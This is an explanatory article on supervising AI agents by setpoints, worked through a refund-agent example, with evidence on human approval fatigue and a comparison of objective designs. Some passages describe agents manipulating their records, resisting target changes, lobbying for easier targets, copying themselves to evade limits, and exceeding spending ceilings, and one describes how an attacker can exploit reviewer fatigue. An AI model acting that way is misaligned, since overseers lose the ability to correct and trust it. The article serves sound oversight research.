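# Overseeing AI agents through behavioral setpoints

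## What it means to steer an agent by setpoints

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser, a code repository or a company's payment system. A person can oversee an agent by approving its actions one at a time, or by choosing a few setpoints and letting the agent decide how to meet them. A setpoint is a target or bound on some quality of the agent's behavior. Common candidates are spending, caution and readiness to ask for help. The supervisor is the person who chooses the setpoints, watches the results and can intervene.

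The term "setpoint" comes from control engineering, where the usual example is a thermostat. A resident sets the dial to 20 °C. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with this setpoint, and runs the heater while the room is too cold. If r(t) is the setpoint at time t and y(t) is the measured temperature, the thermostat acts to bring the error e(t) = r(t) − y(t) toward zero. When the room is at 17 °C, the error is 3 °C and the heater comes on.

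A thermostat involves two loops. In the inner loop, the thermometer reading controls the heater, and the heat changes the reading, all day without anyone's attention. In the outer loop, a resident who feels chilly in the evening turns the dial up. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) uses the thermostat to show that a device can be highly automatic and still leave a person in control. Residents can see the room temperature and the current setting, hear the heating start when they change it, and then forget about it.

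An agent under setpoints has the same structure. In the inner loop, the agent reads a situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, often within seconds. In the outer loop, the supervisor reviews the accumulated results hourly or daily and decides whether to change a setpoint. The counterpart of e(t) is the tracking error, the difference between the behavior a setpoint specifies and the behavior observed.

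### An example: twenty refund agents

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop uses twenty agents to decide customers' refund claims, with one supervisor in charge of them all. Each agent reads a claim and the order history, and then pays, refuses, holds the claim for further checks, or passes the case to a person. The supervisor has three setpoints:

- the refund ceiling, which is the largest refund an agent pays without asking: 200 dollars;
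- the suspicion threshold, which is the level of suspected fraud at which an agent holds a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.7;
- the referral share, which is the share of cases that the agents pass to a person: 10%.

If each agent handles a hundred claims a day, the team makes two thousand decisions. A person who spent thirty seconds approving each one would need almost seventeen hours. With a referral share of 10%, people look at two hundred cases, which takes an hour and forty minutes at the same pace.

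The ceiling and the threshold are bounds that apply to each claim separately. The referral share is a target that applies only to a batch of claims, since an agent either refers a case or does not. The settings also constrain one another, so a supervisor can choose values that each look reasonable but cannot all be met. For example, an agent has to ask a person before it pays more than 200 dollars. If 15% of the day's claims deserve more than that, the agents cannot respect the ceiling and also refer only 10% of cases.

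### Where the thermostat analogy weakens

Temperature can be measured with a sensor in a standard unit. The refund ceiling is measured in dollars, and the referral share can be found by counting. Suspicion can't be measured until someone builds a score and checks what its values mean, for instance whether seven in ten of the claims that score 0.7 turn out to be fraudulent. "Caution" is even harder to measure, because one manager who asks for cautious agents may want fewer payments to fraudsters while another may want fewer honest customers turned away, and these goals call for opposite changes in the agents' behavior.

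Researchers can construct a unit for a word like "caution". *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) measured how large a gamble's reward had to be before agents built on large language models would take it. The agents switched to the gamble at around 125 tokens, whereas a risk-neutral agent would switch at 100, and the gap measures their risk aversion. A supervisor could then ask for a switch at 140 tokens instead of "more caution". But the number applies only to that lottery, and an agent that holds out for 140 tokens there may be no slower to pay a doubtful refund.

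*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes a design closer to a real thermostat. It describes "agency sliders" for three traits: how rigidly an agent keeps to its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. A person sets each slider between −1 and 1. A probe, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, measures the trait, and a controller alters that activity until the probe's reading matches the slider. An adjustment of size 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation on a fixed set of calibration cases. Boddy and Joseph had to devise counterparts to the thermostat's dial, sensor, heater and unit of measurement, and they say the design still needs empirical validation.

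A heater changes little in a room besides its temperature, but pushing a language model toward one behavior can also change others. *RealControlBench* (2026), a comparison of steering methods on three models and five kinds of task, found that gains in the intended behavior can come with losses in accuracy, and that the gains carry over unevenly to unfamiliar inputs. For example, refund agents steered to be more suspicious might also misread order dates more often.

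An agent also writes many of the records its supervisor uses to judge it, whereas a room can't tamper with its thermometer. Boddy and Joseph say one reason to measure an agent's internal activity is that it might strategically manipulate its outputs.

### Supervisory control and shared autonomy

Engineers studied the slow outer loop long before AI agents existed. They call the arrangement supervisory control, in which a person intermittently instructs and monitors a machine that runs its own feedback loop. One early reason for developing it was remote work under the sea and in space, where signals are delayed. A machine that makes its own quick corrections needs only occasional goals from a distant operator.

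The term "supervisory control" comes from the supervision of people, as Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their record of a workshop for the US National Research Council. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The workshop distinguished a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer senses the results of its own actions and corrects them, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In the broad sense, it may just translate a command into detailed steps and carry them out without that feedback. The two can look identical to the supervisor because the supervisor sees everything through the computer.

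Suppose the refund agents have a written instruction to refer about a tenth of their cases, but no one counts the referrals. The instruction works like a heater on a timer, which may produce the right temperature but doesn't adjust on a cold day. If software counts the referrals and reports the count to the agents, they can correct their rate, which closes the loop.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps:

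1. Planning is deciding what the machine should do and when to shut it down. The refund supervisor settles how much fraud the shop will tolerate over the holidays.
2. Instructing is putting the plan into the machine, here by entering the three starting values.
3. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and adjusting its setpoints while it continues.
4. Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop, to stop a task or take it over by hand.
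5. Learning is drawing on the experience to plan better.

These steps repeat at different speeds. The person overseeing the agent alternates quickly between watching and making small adjustments, intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and uses lessons to revise the plan least often. Sheridan and Hennessy call the cycle of watching and adjusting the "inner loop," though in the thermostat example it is part of the outer loop because a person carries it out.

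In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both contribute to the same decisions or movements. A typical case is a robot arm that helps a disabled person eat, like the one Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) built in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. The person pushes a joystick toward a bite of food while the robot adds its own motion. The robot has to infer from the joystick which bite the person wants. In their experiment, an older method, which helps only once it is confident of the goal, took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that confidence and gave assistance only 31% of the time. Their own method moved the fork toward several bites at once while the goal remained uncertain.

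Shared control differs from supervisory control partly in timing. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes shared control, in which human and machine act simultaneously, from traded control, in which they take turns, and classes supervisory control as a special form of trading. The paper gives the example of two people carrying a table while a third calls out "turn around". The carriers share control of the table, while a supervisor with setpoints is more like the person calling out.

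The arrangements also differ in where the goal comes from. In shared autonomy the machine usually infers the goal, whereas with a setpoint the supervisor states it. Javdani and colleagues argue for inference because people often choose among a continuum of goals that they cannot specify precisely, and because earlier studies suggest that making people state their goals worsens collaboration. The argument is strong for eating with a robotic fork, where the goal changes with every mouthful. It is weaker for a refund ceiling, which may stand for weeks and govern thousands of claims, so stating it takes little effort per decision. It is strong again for qualities such as caution, which a supervisor may recognize in a decision but be unable to quantify.

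Supervisory control and shared autonomy overlap in practice. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes the human in many shared-autonomy systems as a leader who defines high-level objectives and monitors the system instead of issuing constant low-level commands. That role is close to supervisory control. The refund team also combines them. Its setpoints are supervisory, but when an agent refers a case with a recommendation and a person decides, the agent and the person share the decision.

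### Setpoints among other forms of oversight

The best-known ordering of such arrangements is the ten-level scale of automation that dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. A refund paid under a setpoint sits at about level 7, but this rating covers only the single payment, not the supervisor's influence over all the payments together. Shneiderman raises a related objection, that putting human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes a separate axis for each.

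*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user who steers by setpoints falls between approver and observer, because they change the targets while the agents are working but approve nothing. An approver may specify before the work begins which actions will need approval, and then waits for requests. An observer can read the logs but has no control except an emergency off switch. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level that fits better, at which an agent acts autonomously within "a bounded authority envelope". It distinguishes this from acting only after human approval.

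A single refund claim can show how setpoints differ from similar methods of oversight. A customer asks for $170 back for a broken lamp, and the agent's refund ceiling is $200. If the agent finds the claim valid, it pays the refund, and the supervisor sees the payment later as part of a total.

Under action approval, the agent would stop until a person accepted or rejected the payment. This gives the closest control over the lamp, but approval tends to become less effective as requests multiply and people stop reading them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes the burden of repeated requests and argues that people should be able to constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action.

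In plan review, the agent proposes to check the photograph, look up the order and offer a refund, and a person amends the plan before work starts, as the consultant does in Feng and colleagues' work. The review covers only the current task, whereas a setpoint also covers future claims.

A hard limit is a bound that software outside the agent enforces and that the agent cannot trade off against other goals. The shop's payment system might reject any refund above 500 dollars. If an agent pays 230 dollars without asking, it has missed its setpoint, which shows up as tracking error; if it tries to pay 600, the payment fails. Shneiderman gives the example of a pump that lets patients dose their own painkillers. The patient decides when to press the trigger, but the pump locks for six to ten minutes after a dose and caps the total over one to four hours. Designers usually leave a margin between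 the setpoint and the hard limit. For example, operators of a reactor rated for 500 °C choose a setpoint well below that temperature.

A stop button halts the agents. This protects against a failure in progress, but it gives them no information about how to behave when they restart.

### Four questions from human-factors research

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined for decades how people supervise robots, aircraft and industrial plants. Four of their questions apply directly to setpoints.

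Workload concerns how much attention each agent needs and therefore how many agents one person can supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy treat one supervisor overseeing many subsystems as normal. They also observe that operators who distrust the automation may spend much extra time checking it, even when it is trustworthy. The number of agents a person can supervise could therefore depend on how much that person trusts them.

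Latency is the delay between a change in behavior and when the supervisor learns of it, or between a new setpoint and its effect. Suppose the shop discovers a false claim only when the warehouse opens an empty return parcel ten days later. A supervisor who changes the suspicion threshold on Monday may change it twice more before the first result arrives.

A mode is a state of the system that changes what the same input, setpoint or action means. Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor is wrong about which mode the system is in. The feeding robot of Javdani and colleagues had a joystick with two directions of movement and three modes, so the same push moved the arm differently in each mode. For the refund team, an overnight fraud alert might turn every hold into a refusal while the supervisor's screen still shows a threshold of 0.7.

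Arbitration is the rule that decides what happens when the person's input and the agent's own choice differ. Farhadi and colleagues describe it as "who controls what and when". An agent may judge that a customer deserves 240 dollars at once, while the ceiling requires it to ask first and the supervisor has just sent a message urging generosity toward flood victims. Many shared-autonomy systems take a weighted average of the two inputs. That works for the speed of a robot arm, but an agent handling a claim cannot average "pay" and "hold".

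## Deciding which decisions to approve and which to leave to a setpoint

Action approval works only if people read the requests. The evidence from 2026, most of it about coding agents, suggests that they often don't, and that they read less carefully as the requests pile up.

### How often people catch a bad request

The largest set of figures comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's account of how people use its own coding agent. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a single action, such as running a command. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed for whole tasks.

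A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. The lower approval rate for plans is ambiguous too. People may read plans more closely, but plans may also be wrong more often, because a plan can be based on a misunderstanding of the whole request, while a command to list some files can hardly go wrong.

A controlled study gives better evidence, because its organizers knew which request was bad. They hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. A classifier that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers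 blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers also added little to the classifier, catching only six commands that it let through. Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so developers at work may read more carefully. The fall during a session may be partly due to people tiring, but those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

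The company found a similar pattern in real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic check. However, sessions were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a model graded the harm.

Neither comparison tests setpoints. The classifier and the person both review actions one at a time, so the results show that people are weak at this kind of review, but they don't show that a supervisor with three dials would do better.

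### What the prompt shows

Fatigue can't explain the whole result, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

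Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file that it had built from raw invoices. Each participant saw one of four displays:

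| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

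Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain because its credible interval includes zero. Participants had good conditions for catching errors, since they made only twelve decisions and half the requests were unsafe. Even so, people with the best display approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Better prompts also take longer to read. If each of the refund supervisor's two hundred referred cases a day took as long as a decision in this study, the supervisor would spend 54 minutes a day on them with the shortest display and an hour and 51 minutes with the best one.

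### Why asking about everything can be less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. A guard, which is software that scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. If ℓ is the number of reviews the person has already done, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to slip. If C is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to ℓ = 25, 60% of them at ℓ = 45, and 20% from ℓ = 65 onward.

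Sending more actions to this reviewer stops the guard from approving dangerous actions that it scored too low, but it also uses up the reviewer's attention. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra request lowers the chance of catching each later danger by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If ten dangerous actions are still to come before the floor is reached, one more request reduces the expected number of later catches by 0.2. The request is worth making only if its own chance of revealing a danger is higher than 0.2.

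Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

The model also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. When a policy sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time. If the policy sends only 26%, the malicious action doesn't get through until the attacker adds about a hundred harmless ones. A refund fraudster might similarly file dozens of odd but honest-looking claims before the false one.

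No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Turan also measured agreement about which actions were risky among three language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The formula includes no recovery after a break, and it starts from perfect attention, whereas Anthropic's testers began at about 17%, below the model's floor. A shop therefore can't use Turan's percentages to decide what share of requests to refer to reviewers. But if real reviewers also get worse as their load grows, the model gives a reason to keep requests that are almost certainly fine out of the queue.

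Clinical software warns hospital staff about drug interactions and similar risks. Staff override many of these warnings, and there is some evidence that they override more of them when the warnings are frequent. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it can't establish that the number of alerts caused the overrides.

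*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload from the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitization from seeing the same alert again and again. Adding staff to review refunds would relieve overload, but each of them might still stop reading a request that always looks the same.

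### What experienced users do instead

People who work with agents for a long time tend to move away from approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

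Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from checking each step to watching and intervening, which would bring them close to supervisory control. But users who approve every step can refuse at the prompt and have little need to interrupt, which explains part of the pattern. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never wanted.

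*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

The finding applies only partly to refunds. A developer can run the code to see whether it works, but the shop may not learn for ten days that a return parcel was empty. The developer also often watches a single agent, while the refund supervisor has twenty, which raises the separate problem of fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise.

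### Standing rules that only say "ask"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of setpoints. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only the cases that a model passed to them. A third wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

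The group with standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested behavior than the group that reviewed every action. This was mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent those decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

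The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They also saw a different selection of actions, because their rules determined which ones came back to them. The experiment was one short simulation with no real money at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the initial sample alone gave a similar result.

These rules were cruder than setpoints. A single spending rule had to cover both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the amount or the recipient. The $200 refund ceiling is one such rule, because it authorizes small payments in advance. But a supervisor who lowers the ceiling in response to every uncertainty will end up approving each action again.

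### A procedure for sorting decisions

Before choosing any values, the designer of a scheme can list the types of decision the agents make and answer five questions about each. How often does it come up? Can someone undo it? What does a single error cost? How soon must the answer come? Can anyone measure whether the result was good? The answers lead to one of four assignments, tried in this order:

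1. Hard limit. If no agent should ever take the action, and software can recognize it in advance, block it outside the agent. A hard limit works at any speed and volume, and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.
2. Plan review. If one choice determines many later actions, have a person read the plan before work starts.
3. Action approval. If a single error is costly and hard to undo, have a person decide each case, provided that the cases are few enough and can wait long enough for someone to read them properly.
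4. Setpoint. If the decision is frequent and each error is cheap or easy to undo, let the agents decide within a target or bound, provided that someone can measure the results.

If a decision fits none of these, such as one that is costly, permanent and too frequent to review, the designer has to change the decision itself. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts, doing dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The shop could hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel a mistaken refund. If nobody can yet measure a decision's results, the designer needs to find a way to measure them before giving it a setpoint.

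The table applies the procedure to six decisions in the refund example, with invented figures.

| Decision | Frequency | Can someone undo it? | Cost of one error | Time available | Can the shop measure the result? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim of up to $200 | 1,500 a day | Rarely | Up to $200 | Minutes | Yes, from returned parcels and audits | Setpoint: refund ceiling |
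| Hold a suspicious claim | 100 a day | Yes, by releasing it | A few days' delay for an honest customer | Minutes | Yes, once the checks finish | Setpoint: suspicion threshold |
| Refuse a claim | 150 a day | Yes, if the customer appeals | The price of the item and perhaps a customer | Hours | Only by reopening a sample | Setpoint, after sampling begins |
| Refund all 600 buyers of a recalled $40 kettle | Every few months | Rarely | Up to $24,000 | A day | Yes | Plan review |
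| Bar a customer from all future refunds | Twice a week | In part | Serious harm to an innocent customer | Days | Poorly | Action approval |
| Pay a claim of more than $500 | Twice a day | Rarely | More than $500 | Days | Yes | Hard limit; a person pays valid claims by hand |

The shop can leave refusals to a setpoint if staff check a random sample of them. Refusals are frequent and a customer can appeal, but many people who are wrongly refused won't bother. If the shop relied on complaints, it would see few and conclude that its agents were accurate. If staff reopen thirty randomly chosen refusals a day, they can estimate the error rate, and the supervisor can set a bound on it.

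In the kettle recall, each payment is only $40, so neither the refund ceiling nor the hard limit would stop a mistaken one. But a person who reviews the plan can notice that it also covers a newer model that isn't part of the recall.

If the plan has many steps, the reviewer may need to check again during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to do so. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time. An early check takes time but leaves fewer steps to search and repeat if something is wrong. The paper's algorithm picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

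In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The scheduling model minimizes time, not harm, and assumes that the person judges correctly at each check. It suits work that an agent can redo. For the kettles, a check after the first twenty payments would limit a mistake to $800 in payments.

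A long record of an agent's steps can't replace a short plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who looked through a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects.

The designer should then count the decisions the scheme refers to people. The refund team gets two hundred referrals a day, four times the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Refund claims are a different task, so 50 isn't a safe maximum, but the comparison is a reason to measure the reviewers' performance as well as the agents'. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, and watching whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer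 could turn it into a performance score.

### Actions that are rare and grave

The case against relying on setpoints is strongest for actions like barring a customer. A setpoint corrects behavior after errors show up, so it needs enough cases to reveal them. At two bans a week, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time makes about five mistakes a year, and the supervisor might wait months to see the first. Each mistake also harms a particular customer, who isn't helped by a low overall error rate. Someone reviewing the proposed ban might know that the customer's "suspicious" address is a women's shelter where dozens of people receive parcels.

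Reviewing every such action can also be practical. In its February study, Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions by agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, sixteen of the refund team's two thousand daily decisions would appear irreversible. In August, Anthropic argued for automatic checks but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on.

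But people are bad at noticing rare errors. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumor in a scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, from 2016, cites a mock baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of threats that people missed. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, reports that radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

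If 19 bans in 20 are justified, the reviewer will come to expect the next one to be justified too, even though judging whether a ban is fair isn't visual search and two requests a week won't tire anyone. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that automation in general leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which their judgment matters most.

The screening research offers only modest help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, from 2017, describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms. For breast screening, the 2016 paper found that planting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people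 screen each image.

With so few bans to decide, the shop can review each one more thoroughly than an ordinary refund. Two people could judge each case separately, with the full order history in front of them, and write down their verdicts before seeing the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues propose recording the verdict first so that the recommendation doesn't anchor the reviewer. At ten minutes per person per case, two bans a week would take forty minutes of staff time.

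## Choosing the setpoints and connecting them to the agent's behavior

Once a designer has assigned a decision to a setpoint, the agent's software has to make the chosen value affect what the agent chooses. The five main methods are weights in an objective, thresholds and constraints, a risk parameter, written instructions, and changes to the activity inside the model. For example, a supervisor who wants fewer overpayments could raise a penalty, lower a ceiling, make the agent more averse to losses, write "be careful with large refunds", or shift the model's internal activity toward caution. These methods require different things of the supervisor and fail in different ways, and each needs testing to see whether behavior follows the setting.

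### Weights in an objective

An agent with a weighted objective scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. For an action a, the score is

S(a) = w₁q₁(a) + w₂q₂(a) + … + wₙqₙ(a),

where each q measures one quality of the action, such as its speed or cost. The supervisor sets the weights, w₁ to wₙ.

Suppose a refund agent gains one point for each minute it takes off a customer's wait and loses five points for each dollar it pays above the $200 ceiling without asking. A customer has a valid claim for $230. If the agent pays at once, it loses 30 × 5 = 150 points for exceeding the ceiling. If approval takes an hour, paying at once gains 60 points, so the agent asks. If the approval queue grows to three hours, paying at once gains 180 points, so the agent pays without asking.

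The supervisor can raise the penalty, but this only lengthens the wait at which the agent stops asking:

| Penalty per dollar over the ceiling | Penalty for this claim | Agent pays without asking if the wait exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 points | 2.5 hours |
| 50 points | 1,500 points | 25 hours |
| 500 points | 15,000 points | 250 hours |

With a penalty of 50 points, the agent still pays a claim that arrives on Friday evening and would otherwise wait 48 hours for a person. A large enough gain in speed outweighs any finite penalty, so the penalty works as a limit only if the designer knows the longest possible wait and sets the penalty high enough to outweigh it. If the supervisor is happy to overrun by $30 to spare someone a weekend's wait, a weight is the right tool.

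Weights also don't let the supervisor specify the desired level directly. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this argument about training neural networks, where designers often add a requirement to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. The coefficient sets the rate at which the requirement trades off against performance, so it determines the resulting level only indirectly. In one example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that came within one percentage point of that target.

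Sometimes no coefficient gives the right level. Suppose a second look by a person is worth about two points on every refund claim, and the supervisor sets a penalty for referring one. The agents refer everything if the penalty is 1.9 points and nothing if it is 2.1, and no penalty makes them refer 10%. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a smooth problem: minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε. But minimizing cos x + c sin x gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which makes cos x as large as possible.

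One remedy is to have software adjust the weight. If g is the measured level, ε the limit and η a small step size, the weight λ changes after each measurement:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε)).

If agents refer 15% of cases when the limit is 10%, the penalty weight on referrals rises until the share falls. This works like a thermostat, and the supervisor only has to set the limit, ε, as a share of cases. The adjustments can overshoot, though, and in the cosine problem Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct answer only with a controller that damped them. They also note that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

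They don't object to weights for soft preferences. For firm requirements, they also argue that stated limits are better for accountability, because raising a limit is a visible change that others can question, while lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning.

### Aiming for enough instead of as much as possible

Some researchers propose a different objective, modeled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. The agent has several targets and loses points for missing them in either direction:

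R = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)².

The supervisor sets the targets. The best possible score is zero, so an agent that has reached all its targets gains nothing by doing more. Because the misses are squared, equally weighted targets favor several small misses over one large miss of the same total size. For example, an agent loses 100 points for missing one target by ten units, but only 50 for missing two targets by five units each.

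Advocates say such agents would be easier to correct. An agent that already has enough of everything has little to lose from a pause, and one built to expect changing targets would treat a new target as normal. But the formula alone doesn't create that expectation. If an agent cares about today's target, changing it makes things worse by the agent's current standard, so the agent has a reason to resist. To avoid this, the designer would have to score the agent against whatever target is in force, but the agent might then try to persuade the supervisor to set easier targets.

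Critics of the proposal worry about agents that build other agents. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort slightly unpleasant won't build a fortress around the bin to make the count a little more certain. But it could copy its own code, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Advocates reply that this has a downside for the original agent, because it is responsible for what its copy does and the fortress would harm its other targets. Critics had already argued that having other goals wouldn't stop the agent, because it could attend to them while the copy works. The advocates' reply therefore depends on whether the agent has targets that the copy's work would disturb, such as a spending target. For refund agents, the shop can avoid the problem by setting a hard limit that denies them permission to start new agents.

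A more sympathetic view is that the design suits agents that have roughly human abilities and speed and can't make many copies of themselves. Even for such agents, it may be unreliable with current language models. In long simulations by advocates of the approach, models that at first kept to their targets sometimes switched to maximizing a single goal, and they usually didn't switch back.

A homeostatic target isn't a hard limit either. Suppose the targets are a wait of 10 minutes and an overrun of zero dollars, with squared deviations weighted by 1 and 1,000. Overpaying by $30 adds a penalty of 900,000 points. Leaving the customer to wait 2,880 minutes over the weekend adds about 8.2 million, so the agent pays the extra $30.

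### Thresholds, constraints and limits in code

With a constraint, the agent chooses the action with the highest value f(a) among those for which g(a) ≤ ε, where the supervisor sets ε. This excludes any action that breaks the constraint, however high its value. If ε is $200, the agent won't pay $230 without asking, no matter how long the wait is.

That guarantee is only as reliable as whatever compares each payment with the ceiling. A language model making the comparison itself can forget the ceiling or misread the amount. The ceiling becomes a hard limit if ordinary code checks the amount before each payment goes out and, when it is too high, blocks the payment or sends it to a person.

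Coding agents already have such checks, though in different places. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), which compares vendors' documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code checks individual actions against permission rules and can also run them in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox and requires approval for actions that would go beyond it.

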